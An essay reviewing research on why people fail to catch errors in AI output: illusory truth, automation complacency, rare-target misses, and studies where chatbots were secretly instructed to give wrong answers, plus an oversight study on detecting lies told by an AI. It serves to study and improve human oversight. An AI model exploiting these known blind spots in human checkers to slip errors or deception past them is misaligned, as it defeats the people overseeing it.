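In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, made it seem truer even when it contradicted what people knew. Failing to use relevant knowledge that one has is called knowledge neglect. Researchers had long assumed that repetition could fool people only about things they did not know.

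Fazio's team compared two accounts of how people judge a statement. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the other, they can judge by fluency before searching their memory. The fluency-first account fitted the data better. If it is right, expertise protects a checker less than one would hope, because an expert may judge a fluent enough sentence without consulting what they know.

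*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion, arguing that the knowledge-first account had lost partly because it treated knowledge as equally easy to use on true and false statements. Rejecting a false statement requires finding the right fact and then noticing the conflict, whereas recognising a true one requires only a match with memory. Once the knowledge-first account was changed to allow for this difference, the two accounts did about equally well on seven existing datasets.

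The same researchers then ran an experiment with 198 people that included some very implausible statements. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on implausible ones, and the knowledge-first account fitted much better. So knowledge protects people to some extent, at least when the falsehood is blatant, but the errors that get past a checker are mostly plausible ones.

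Their other experiment is closer to everyday checking, where a person may open the right source before judging a claim. Before each statement, 126 students saw either a helpful fact or an irrelevant one. For the false claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful fact was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Students were far better at telling true statements from false ones after a helpful fact. Their ratings of the two differed by 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 after an irrelevant fact. Repetition made statements seem truer by about the same amount in both cases, but it mattered less after a helpful fact because students had better information to judge by.

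People also miss errors they have never seen before. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know that the Ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, studied this "Moses illusion" in four experiments with 914 people. In the first, 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained such an error. The instructions said some questions might be unanswerable, and "can't say" was always an option.

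The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions (the catch rate, in the terms used for AI output) and 11% of the sound ones (the false rejection rate). They gave the "two" type of answer to 49% of the faulty questions. Ignorance explains only part of this, because other students from the same population got about 70% right when asked directly for the key names and terms, such as who took the animals onto the Ark.

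Lack of effort does not fully explain the students' errors. Later experiments in the series paid people for correct answers and fined them for wrong ones, which reduced the illusion only slightly. The favoured explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare a sentence with what they know only until enough of it fits. A question that mentions animals, an ark and a biblical patriarch fits well enough. The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated it, replaced Moses with Richard Nixon in the question.

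This suggests that the hardest AI errors to see are those close to the truth, such as the right court with the wrong year, or a real drug at another drug's dose. A checker who notices an absurd error, like Nixon in place of Noah, may still miss a more plausible one, like Moses.

Directing attention to the suspect detail helps. Erickson and Mattson's original questions fooled people 52% of the time. When they moved the name to the front of the sentence and asked whether the statement was true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%. Because they changed the word order and the task together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but either effect would be a reason to check an AI answer name by name and number by number instead of reading it through. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite studies in which expertise or harder-to-read text weakened the illusion.

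Proofreading poses the same difficulty. People often miss mistakes in their own drafts because they know what a sentence is supposed to say and can read the intended word in place of the one on the page. Familiarity can also help, because a reader who already understands a text has more attention to spare for its details. The effect probably depends on the error. A reader who knows the text can easily supply a missing "not" without noticing, but may be more likely to spot a garbled word. Someone on the fifth revision of an AI's report can miss errors as a writer does, because they already know what the report is supposed to say, even though they did not write it.

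### Thinking one could have produced the answer

People checking an answer must also judge their own knowledge, if only to decide whether to look something up. Seeing the answer can distort that judgement. Koriat and Bjork asked students to study word pairs and, as soon as each pair disappeared from the screen, to estimate how likely they were to recall the second word when later shown only the first.

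The experiment depended on the order of the words in each pair. "Kittens" brings "cats" to mind for 72% of people, but "cats" brings "kittens" to mind for only 2%, because "cats" suggests other words more strongly. When people can see both words, the pair looks equally obvious in either order. The 20 students got some pairs in the easy order and some in the hard one.

| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
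|---|---|---|
| Easy direction (kittens–cats) | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Hard direction (cats–kittens) | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated words | 37.3% | 24.3% |

The students' predictions were almost perfect in the easy direction but 15 points too high in the hard direction. The same overconfidence appeared in another experiment with pairs such as "bed" and "night", which seem closely linked when seen together, although neither word tends to bring the other to mind. Koriat and Bjork therefore stress that the overconfidence comes from answers that seem obvious only in hindsight, not from seeing an answer in itself.

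AI explanations often fit the question so well that readers may feel they would have thought of them. If someone asks why a shop's profits fell and the AI answers that shipping costs rose, they may not consider other causes that would also fit, such as rent, theft or a price cut. Koriat and Bjork make this point about words. They argue that rival answers matter a great deal to someone who has only the question, but go unnoticed once one answer is present.

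Koriat and Bjork's experiments measured predictions about memory, with 16 to 24 students in each. None of the students had to find an error, so going from "I would have remembered that" to "I know enough to check this" is an inference, though some related results make it more plausible. Koriat and Bjork describe a study in which people who had solved an anagram themselves predicted well how hard others would find it, while people who saw the solution alongside it did much worse. In another study, people tapped the rhythm of a well-known song and expected listeners to name it half the time, but fewer than 3% succeeded.

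Hiding the answer corrects much of the error. People predict their recall far more accurately if they wait a while after studying a pair of words and then see only the first word when making the prediction. The improvement does not occur if they wait equally long but see both words. In a follow-up, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, Koriat and Bjork found that delaying the judgement and taking a test each reduced the overconfidence. By analogy, a person who wants to know whether they understand an AI's answer well enough to check it can test this better by closing the window and trying to explain the answer than by rereading it, which keeps the answer in view.

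### What producing an answer changes

Two older lines of research support the habit of making one's own attempt first. The generation effect is the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. In the standard experiment, which Slamecka and Graf introduced in 1978, some people read complete pairs such as "rapid–fast". Others saw "rapid", the letter "f" and a rule, here that the two words are synonyms, and had to produce "fast" themselves. The people who produced the words later remembered more of them than the people who read them.

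In experiments on the testing effect published in 2006, Roediger and Karpicke had students read short prose passages and then either reread them or write down as much as they could remember. The students who had reread the passages recalled more a few minutes later, but those who had tested themselves recalled more days later. Rereading therefore gave better results at the time when students are likely to judge which method works.

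Both effects have held up in many later experiments, and they suggest that writing down an answer before consulting an AI helps people in several ways. The attempt exposes gaps in their knowledge before the AI's answer can make the solution seem obvious. It makes them recall what they do know, which readers of the Moses question often fail to do. It also gives them something to compare with the AI's answer. Someone who has estimated a total of about 4,000 will be startled if the AI gives 40,000, while someone who has made no estimate may find that figure reasonable.

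Over time, recalling facts and methods should keep them available for later checks. This is a prediction about knowledge. Whether people who use AI actually lose skills is a separate question with its own evidence.

The habit may help less than these effects suggest. In a typical generation experiment, the clues are so strong that nearly everyone produces the right word. Someone trying a hard tax question may well get it wrong, and then either reject a correct AI answer because it differs from theirs or feel reassured when the AI makes the same mistake. Neither line of research measured how many errors people caught in someone else's work. Trials in which people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's test the habit more directly.

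The materials also limit all these findings. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies in its field use trivia statements, which researchers usually choose because few people know whether they are true. An AI's report on a company's accounts is much longer, its claims depend on one another, and its reader often has some expertise and a reason to care. Even a modest change in material can matter. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, the illusory truth effect was 0.41 for standard statements and 0.17 for news headlines, possibly because people read headlines more warily.

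Length could make checking easier or harder. A false claim in a long answer has more chances to contradict something else in the answer, which can't happen with a single trivia statement. But a long answer also has more sentences that readers may only partly compare with what they remember, and it may repeat the error more often.

Above all, the participants in these experiments could check answers only against their own memories. A person who adds up the column, opens the cited judgment or runs the program does not need to remember the right answer, and the fluency of the AI's prose does not affect the result. They still have to choose which figures and citations to check, however, and if they choose only those that look wrong, they may miss errors that are fluently written. Checking some claims at random, or every claim of a certain kind, avoids this.

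## Experiments on people monitoring automation that rarely fails

People who check AI output usually have other work to do, and most of what they check is right. Participants in the older automation experiments were in a similar position because they had to monitor an automatic system while doing other work. The systems were simple enough that the experimenters knew exactly when each failure occurred and could count how often participants noticed.

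### Watching gauges while flying

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults did three jobs at once in a simulated cockpit. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of the tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for malfunctions. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring.

When a gauge's pointer shifted from its normal position, the computer usually detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the problem in four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to see that the pointer was off and press the right key before the fault corrected itself. The participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, though they were also told to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

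Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The experimenters varied how many the computer caught, and whether that number changed over time.

| Reliability of the automation | Malfunctions it caught, of 16 | Left for the person in ten minutes | Left for the person in the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 | 70 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

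In the first block, people with constant and variable automation did about equally well. In every later block, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the computer's failures. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. People used to constant automation then improved, but did not catch up with the other group.

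The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who meet a system that always behaves the same way make up their minds about it early and stop re-examining it. Participants with such a system did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks than anyone else, which counts against the simpler explanation that they were putting their effort into those tasks instead.

More surprisingly, when the computer's reliability was constant, people whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were not significantly better at noticing them than people whose computer missed two. Each group had only about six people, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, Moray defends operators who seldom look at an instrument that almost never fails, and that defence does not fit someone whose automation misses nearly half the faults.

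Participants who had stopped looking at the gauges had little chance of finding out how many malfunctions they were missing. A missed malfunction fixed itself and had no further consequences, and only a correct key press brought feedback.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern in 40 people, with a large gap opening after about 20 minutes. They also found that people who had nothing to do except watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the problem was divided attention, not monitoring itself. This suggests that a person who stops other work to read an AI's answer is much more likely to catch its errors than one who glances at it between emails.

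Even the better of the two constant systems missed one malfunction in eight, which is far from rare. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with systems that were at least 99% reliable, but they had not tested any. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) addressed this question with two studies of the effects of reliability, trust, experience with the system and monitoring complexity. Bailey's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), had concluded that with highly reliable systems, complex tasks and long experience "may severely impair" people's ability to notice unexpected states. If this also holds for AI, experience with a system does not protect users from missing its errors.

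### Following advice from a machine one does not fully trust

In Skitka's flight experiment, described earlier, students with an automated aid missed many of the events it failed to flag and followed most of its wrong instructions. 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they guessed on average that the aid had flagged 81% of events, when it had flagged 94%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much, so overestimating the aid's reliability probably doesn't explain their errors.

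The students had a fairly low opinion of the aid but followed it anyway. Reminding users that AI makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, since they can agree and carry on as before. Students with the aid also tracked the target no better than those without it, and found the session just as hard.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the fact, and it may be that being careful led pilots to describe themselves as accountable.

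Some of the pilots also "remembered" readings that had not been there. They had expected these readings to accompany the event, and reported seeing them when they later explained their decisions. Employees asked whether they checked an AI's figures could likewise sincerely report checks they had not made.

In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directions people followed, but not the number of unflagged events they missed. A plausible reason is that people have nothing to remind them of their training when the automation flags nothing. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports no benefit from training.

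### Why people miss rare targets

Visual search experiments test what happens when people do check one item after another for something that is hardly ever there, a question the flight experiments leave open. In the best known, published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searched images for a target that was present in either half of the images or only 1%. As *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, people missed a far larger share of the targets when they were rare, which is the low-prevalence effect mentioned earlier.

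Radiologists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

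*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Search task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% (present in 50% of images) | 30% (present in 1%) |
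| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (each kind above 1%) | 73% (each kind below 0.15%) |

The mammogram result matters most because the readers were experts doing their real job. Of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven in the later session, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. But the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues point out that staff in a working clinic would notice if the rate were raised to 50%. They doubt that motivation explains the gap, because they would expect radiologists to try harder when they think the patients are real.

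*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they saw one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. But the shift is large enough that it would remain after a substantial correction.

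On this account, people search for rare things much as Ben checked answers earlier. The mammogram figures fit this account less well. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the later session. By the formula used for Ana and Ben, their sensitivity was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so they may also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue in the clinic. That estimate is rough because there were only 50 cancers, each read by one person in the clinic.

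People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons at once. They want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner when they have not found one. Eye-tracking studies summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In some fast tasks, the misses may be partly motor errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly.

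This behavior is usually sensible. As Evans and colleagues point out, someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer should want a lot of evidence. But the behavior becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

### From gauges and X-rays to AI text

People could be better or worse at checking in everyday AI use than in these experiments. In the flight simulations, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see the fault, whereas a person can read a false sentence in an AI's answer without recognising that it is false. The flight experiments therefore mostly measure whether people look, and their catch rates may overestimate how often people notice errors in AI answers.

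Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, question whether the older results apply to generative AI. They divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and specifying the action. Generative AI does all four at once, on any subject, for people with no training in its use. Their main example is the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while it works but worsens them when it fails, named for the way taller trees fall harder. They say that researchers had established such effects only with trained operators in narrow domains, and that nobody yet knows whether the effects persist, grow or change form with generative AI.

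That warning is fair, but "trained" can mean very little here. Participants in the 1992 flight simulation had ten minutes of practice, and Skitka's students had two five-minute practice flights. Many office workers have spent far longer with a chatbot. However, the participants had a narrow task with clear rules about what counted as a fault, and AI users often have no such rules.

The low-prevalence effect depends heavily on feedback, which makes it harder to apply to AI. In the meta-analysis, telling people after every image whether they had been right enlarged the shift by almost one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing.

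Without feedback, the effect can shrink, vanish or reverse. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items into categories one at a time, without learning whether they were right. When one category became rarer, they began to put more borderline items into it. A reader of AI text might similarly start flagging clumsy phrases once the glaring errors are gone. In another experiment, described by Caruso and colleagues, people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger, a task a little like comparing a claim with its source. They were more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback.

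AI users rarely find out whether each answer was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate their problem. But when nobody complains about an email or a program runs, that feels like feedback, even if an error got through. Repeated often enough, this could teach users to expect no errors, just as real confirmations do, though that is a guess these experiments did not test.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier example of a better AI model assumed that the catch rate fell from 70% to 40%. This is a steeper drop than either the laboratory searchers or the radiologists showed, even though targets became far rarer for them. Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis also had target rates between 2% and 5%. Few had rates below 1%, where a good AI's error rate might be on easy questions.

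On the other hand, people checking AI text don't know what they are looking for, as searchers usually do. An error may be a wrong date, a missing exception or a made-up quotation. Even if errors are fairly common overall, each kind can be very rare, as the illegal items in the game were.

People looking for one kind of error can miss another. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The experimenters had placed a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans, and 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report it. The paper also describes a long-known problem in radiology, where someone who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to report a second. Similarly, a reader who finds an obvious mistake in an AI report may check the rest less carefully than they should, for example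 by correcting a typing error without checking the figures.

### What has reduced the misses

Researchers have tried many ways to make people catch rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them half of the image at a time. Using eye-tracking to show people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not make them more thorough. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

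Changing the question worked better. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there. This method produces a suspect in every image, though the great majority have no target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a target. For AI output, the equivalent would be to ask which claim is most likely to be wrong and then look that claim up. Looking it up might avoid the weakness of the second step, because the reader would check the claim against a source instead of relying on an impression, but none of these experiments tested this.

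Misleading people about their performance can also improve it. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which searchers found more targets after the computer falsely told them they had missed some. In a mammogram task, however, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. An employer could hardly keep using false reports for long, but honest reports of the errors people missed might have a similar effect.

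The best-supported remedy is to plant fake targets. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to take more training. The system is mainly used to train and monitor screeners, but planted targets may also help people find real ones.

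Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In one part of the experiment, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either in a batch halfway through or scattered among the rest. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the real Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies, and only batches of frequent targets raised detection, but they also raised false alarms.

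When another 160 students had to search for both Ts and Os, planting only Ts helped them find Ts but not Os. A later eye-tracking experiment suggested why. With planted targets, students found 75.6% of the real ones, up from 68.0%, but they looked at no more of the display before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the target the experimenters had planted most often.

A firm that plants wrong dates in AI reports should therefore expect its staff to get better at finding wrong dates, but maybe not at noticing an invented source or a missing warning. To be useful, the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, including the plausible ones that are hardest to make up. Keeping a record of the mistakes people have found makes this easier.

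This remedy could also require many planted errors. In the scattered version of the first experiment, the planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, ten of them wrong. Reaching 25% would take another 320 answers with planted errors, and reading those for five minutes each would take about 27 hours. Fewer may be enough, since students in the two-letter experiment gained slightly from a letter planted only ten times among 150 ordinary displays. But because the remedy works by making errors seem common, it requires more planted errors as the AI improves.

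Planting test cases may not be the best use of that time, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. But pairs of people did no better than individuals in the cockpit, so a second reader may not help with checking AI output. The results may differ because two screeners can each read the mammogram independently, while a crew shares one aid and one situation.

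Planted errors can also measure what share of errors people catch, whether or not they make anyone more alert. The proposal to audit the people who rate AI output uses them this way, and Evans and colleagues suggested their method as a routine way to assess radiologists. Their inserted cases had invented names and histories, and the researchers blocked them from any official report. Someone who plants false figures in a company's AI drafts needs an equally reliable way to remove them.

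Letting people see more failures may not be enough to make them better at catching them. In the 1992 flight simulation, people using a computer with constant, low reliability had 70 failures to catch in the first ten blocks. People using one with variable reliability had only 45, but caught a much larger share. If the researchers were right about the cause, people need to learn that a system's reliability can change, and training with a constant error rate may not teach them that. An AI user might learn it by trying the same tool on subjects where it is strong and on subjects where it is weak.

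Another proposal is to hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again, and repeated this four times. When people took a task back, they did no worse than a comparison group that had never had one automated. While one task was automated, they did somewhat better at some of the others, but this benefit faded with practice.

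Participants supervised the automation poorly between manual turns. The experimenters had built small irregularities into the automated task, and participants later reported 50% of them when that task was tracking, 40% when it was the gauges and 25% when it was the fuel. Each group had only six people, and the experiment did not measure whether manual work made them better at catching failures later. The experiment suggests that regular turns without the automation need not disrupt the work, at least when they are ten minutes apart. A different risk is that pilots who leave the flying to automation for much longer may lose manual skill.

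## Experiments in which some of the AI's answers are wrong

A chatbot's wrong answer, unlike a shifted pointer in the flight simulations, can come with a convincing explanation. To study how people deal with such answers, researchers either instruct an AI to give wrong answers or pick questions that it gets wrong, and then count how often people accept those answers.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

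In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

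In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

These averages understate the chatbot's influence on people who consulted it, because participants opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles. On those puzzles, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 27 points and a right answer raised it by about 46, assuming the chatbot had no effect on the other puzzles.

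Once people had opened the chat, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their catch rate was about 20% and their false rejection rate about 7%. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who seemed to follow a wrong answer would therefore have given it without help. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the experiment randomly assigned who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

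Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which means handing over part of a task while still thinking about it. The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure scrutiny. The researchers counted a trial as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. A person who worked through the explanation and found it convincing therefore counted the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

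Across all three studies, which involved 1,372 people, surrender in this sense occurred in 73.2% of the trials where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People rejected the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but gave a wrong answer of their own in the other 7.1%.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Trust and reliance may each have affected the other, because people rated their trust after the puzzles, when some had just relied on the chatbot seven times.

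### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The figures below for puzzles with the chatbot cover only people who opened it at least twice.

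| | Solved without the chatbot | Solved when it was right | Solved when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Regular users who had 30 seconds and a correct answer from the chatbot solved 71.3% of the puzzles, far more than people with no chatbot and no time limit. The time limit did not significantly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, but it made errors harder to correct. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, and rejected it but failed to solve the puzzle 13.8% of the time. Some of these failures may have been people running out of time, which the researchers counted as a wrong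 answer.

Bonuses and feedback helped much more. They raised the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed more of the right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had not merely become more suspicious. By the formula used for Ana and Ben, sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2, though these figures are rough because they pool many people and puzzles. One likely reason for the improvement is that people thought harder about the puzzles, since they also solved far more of them without the chatbot.

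Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong answers. People with bonuses and feedback, including those who rarely used the chatbot, solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong and 64.2% when they did not have it. The bonus and the feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. An employer can offer a bonus for accuracy, but can give instant feedback on every answer only if somebody already knows the right answers.

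### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

When someone checking an AI's answer has no way to tell whether it is right, the best response is to admit it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people do this. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

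The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Stronger models often knew the answers, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed to identify the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy.

In the first four experiments, people with access to the AI chose whether to ask it. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. Three of the experiments also included groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

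| Experiment | No stakes, without AI | No stakes, with AI | Stakes, without AI | Stakes, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: optional advice | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: repeat of 1a | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for its advice. They also got fewer answers right. In the groups without stakes, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must therefore have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers people didn't know.

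Financial stakes had a limited effect. Among people who had AI, those with money at stake asked for advice somewhat less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the last experiment, people with stakes and AI got about 14% of the answers right and 79% wrong, and lost an average of 39 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 4 cents, and declining every question would have avoided any loss.

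Accepting the AI's advice could have been sensible delegation even though the advice was usually wrong, because the participants did not know that it was. Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing otherwise. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, people with stakes and AI reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. They misjudged the AI, but answering was generally the right choice given what they believed.

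People without AI also answered many questions despite low confidence. Those with stakes answered 79% of the questions, though they reported average confidence of only 37.7. Declining may feel like failing the task, whereas an AI's answer gives people something respectable to write down. The researchers leave open whether people with AI answered because they trusted it, because having an answer made it easier to commit, or because its fluency stopped them from noticing their own doubt.

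### Help that works best when the AI is right

If people and AI make different mistakes, someone who knew when to overrule the AI could be right more often than either would be alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested this on tasks closer to real oversight, including spotting unsafe plans, detecting lies told by an AI and answering factual questions. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. They usually grouped three raters into a "committee" and used their most common answer.

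Committees without AI help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Anyone who could identify those items would have a good reason to keep people involved.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Google's Gemini model split the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table separates out the items each model got wrong when it answered alone.

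| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% without help, 61.7% with it | 36.7% without help, 20.6% with it | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% without help, 64.5% with it | 36.2% without help, 21.8% with it | +11.5 points |

Sonnet would get 347 of 1,000 typical items wrong. With its suggestions, committees would get about 56 fewer of those 347 items right and about 48 more of the other 653. Their overall accuracy would barely change, but they would lose nearly half of their useful corrections. On unsafe plans in one of the datasets, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the first kind of help and to 84.9% with the second.

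Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On two datasets, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Picking at random from two or three answers would have been right more often. The raters did not know how Sonnet had ranked the answers, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the rationale for the top-ranked answer was more persuasive, or the wrong answer appealed to people for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

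The subtask method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on one dataset Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks. In most sessions it left none blank, so the raters mainly reviewed its work.

The researchers do not attribute these differences to the help. The groups came from separate studies, and the researchers cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also sorted the items by the answers a model gave on its own, but raters did not always see those answers. On two datasets, that model could search the web while the assistant could not. Some raters may therefore have received bad advice on questions that the model answered correctly on its own.

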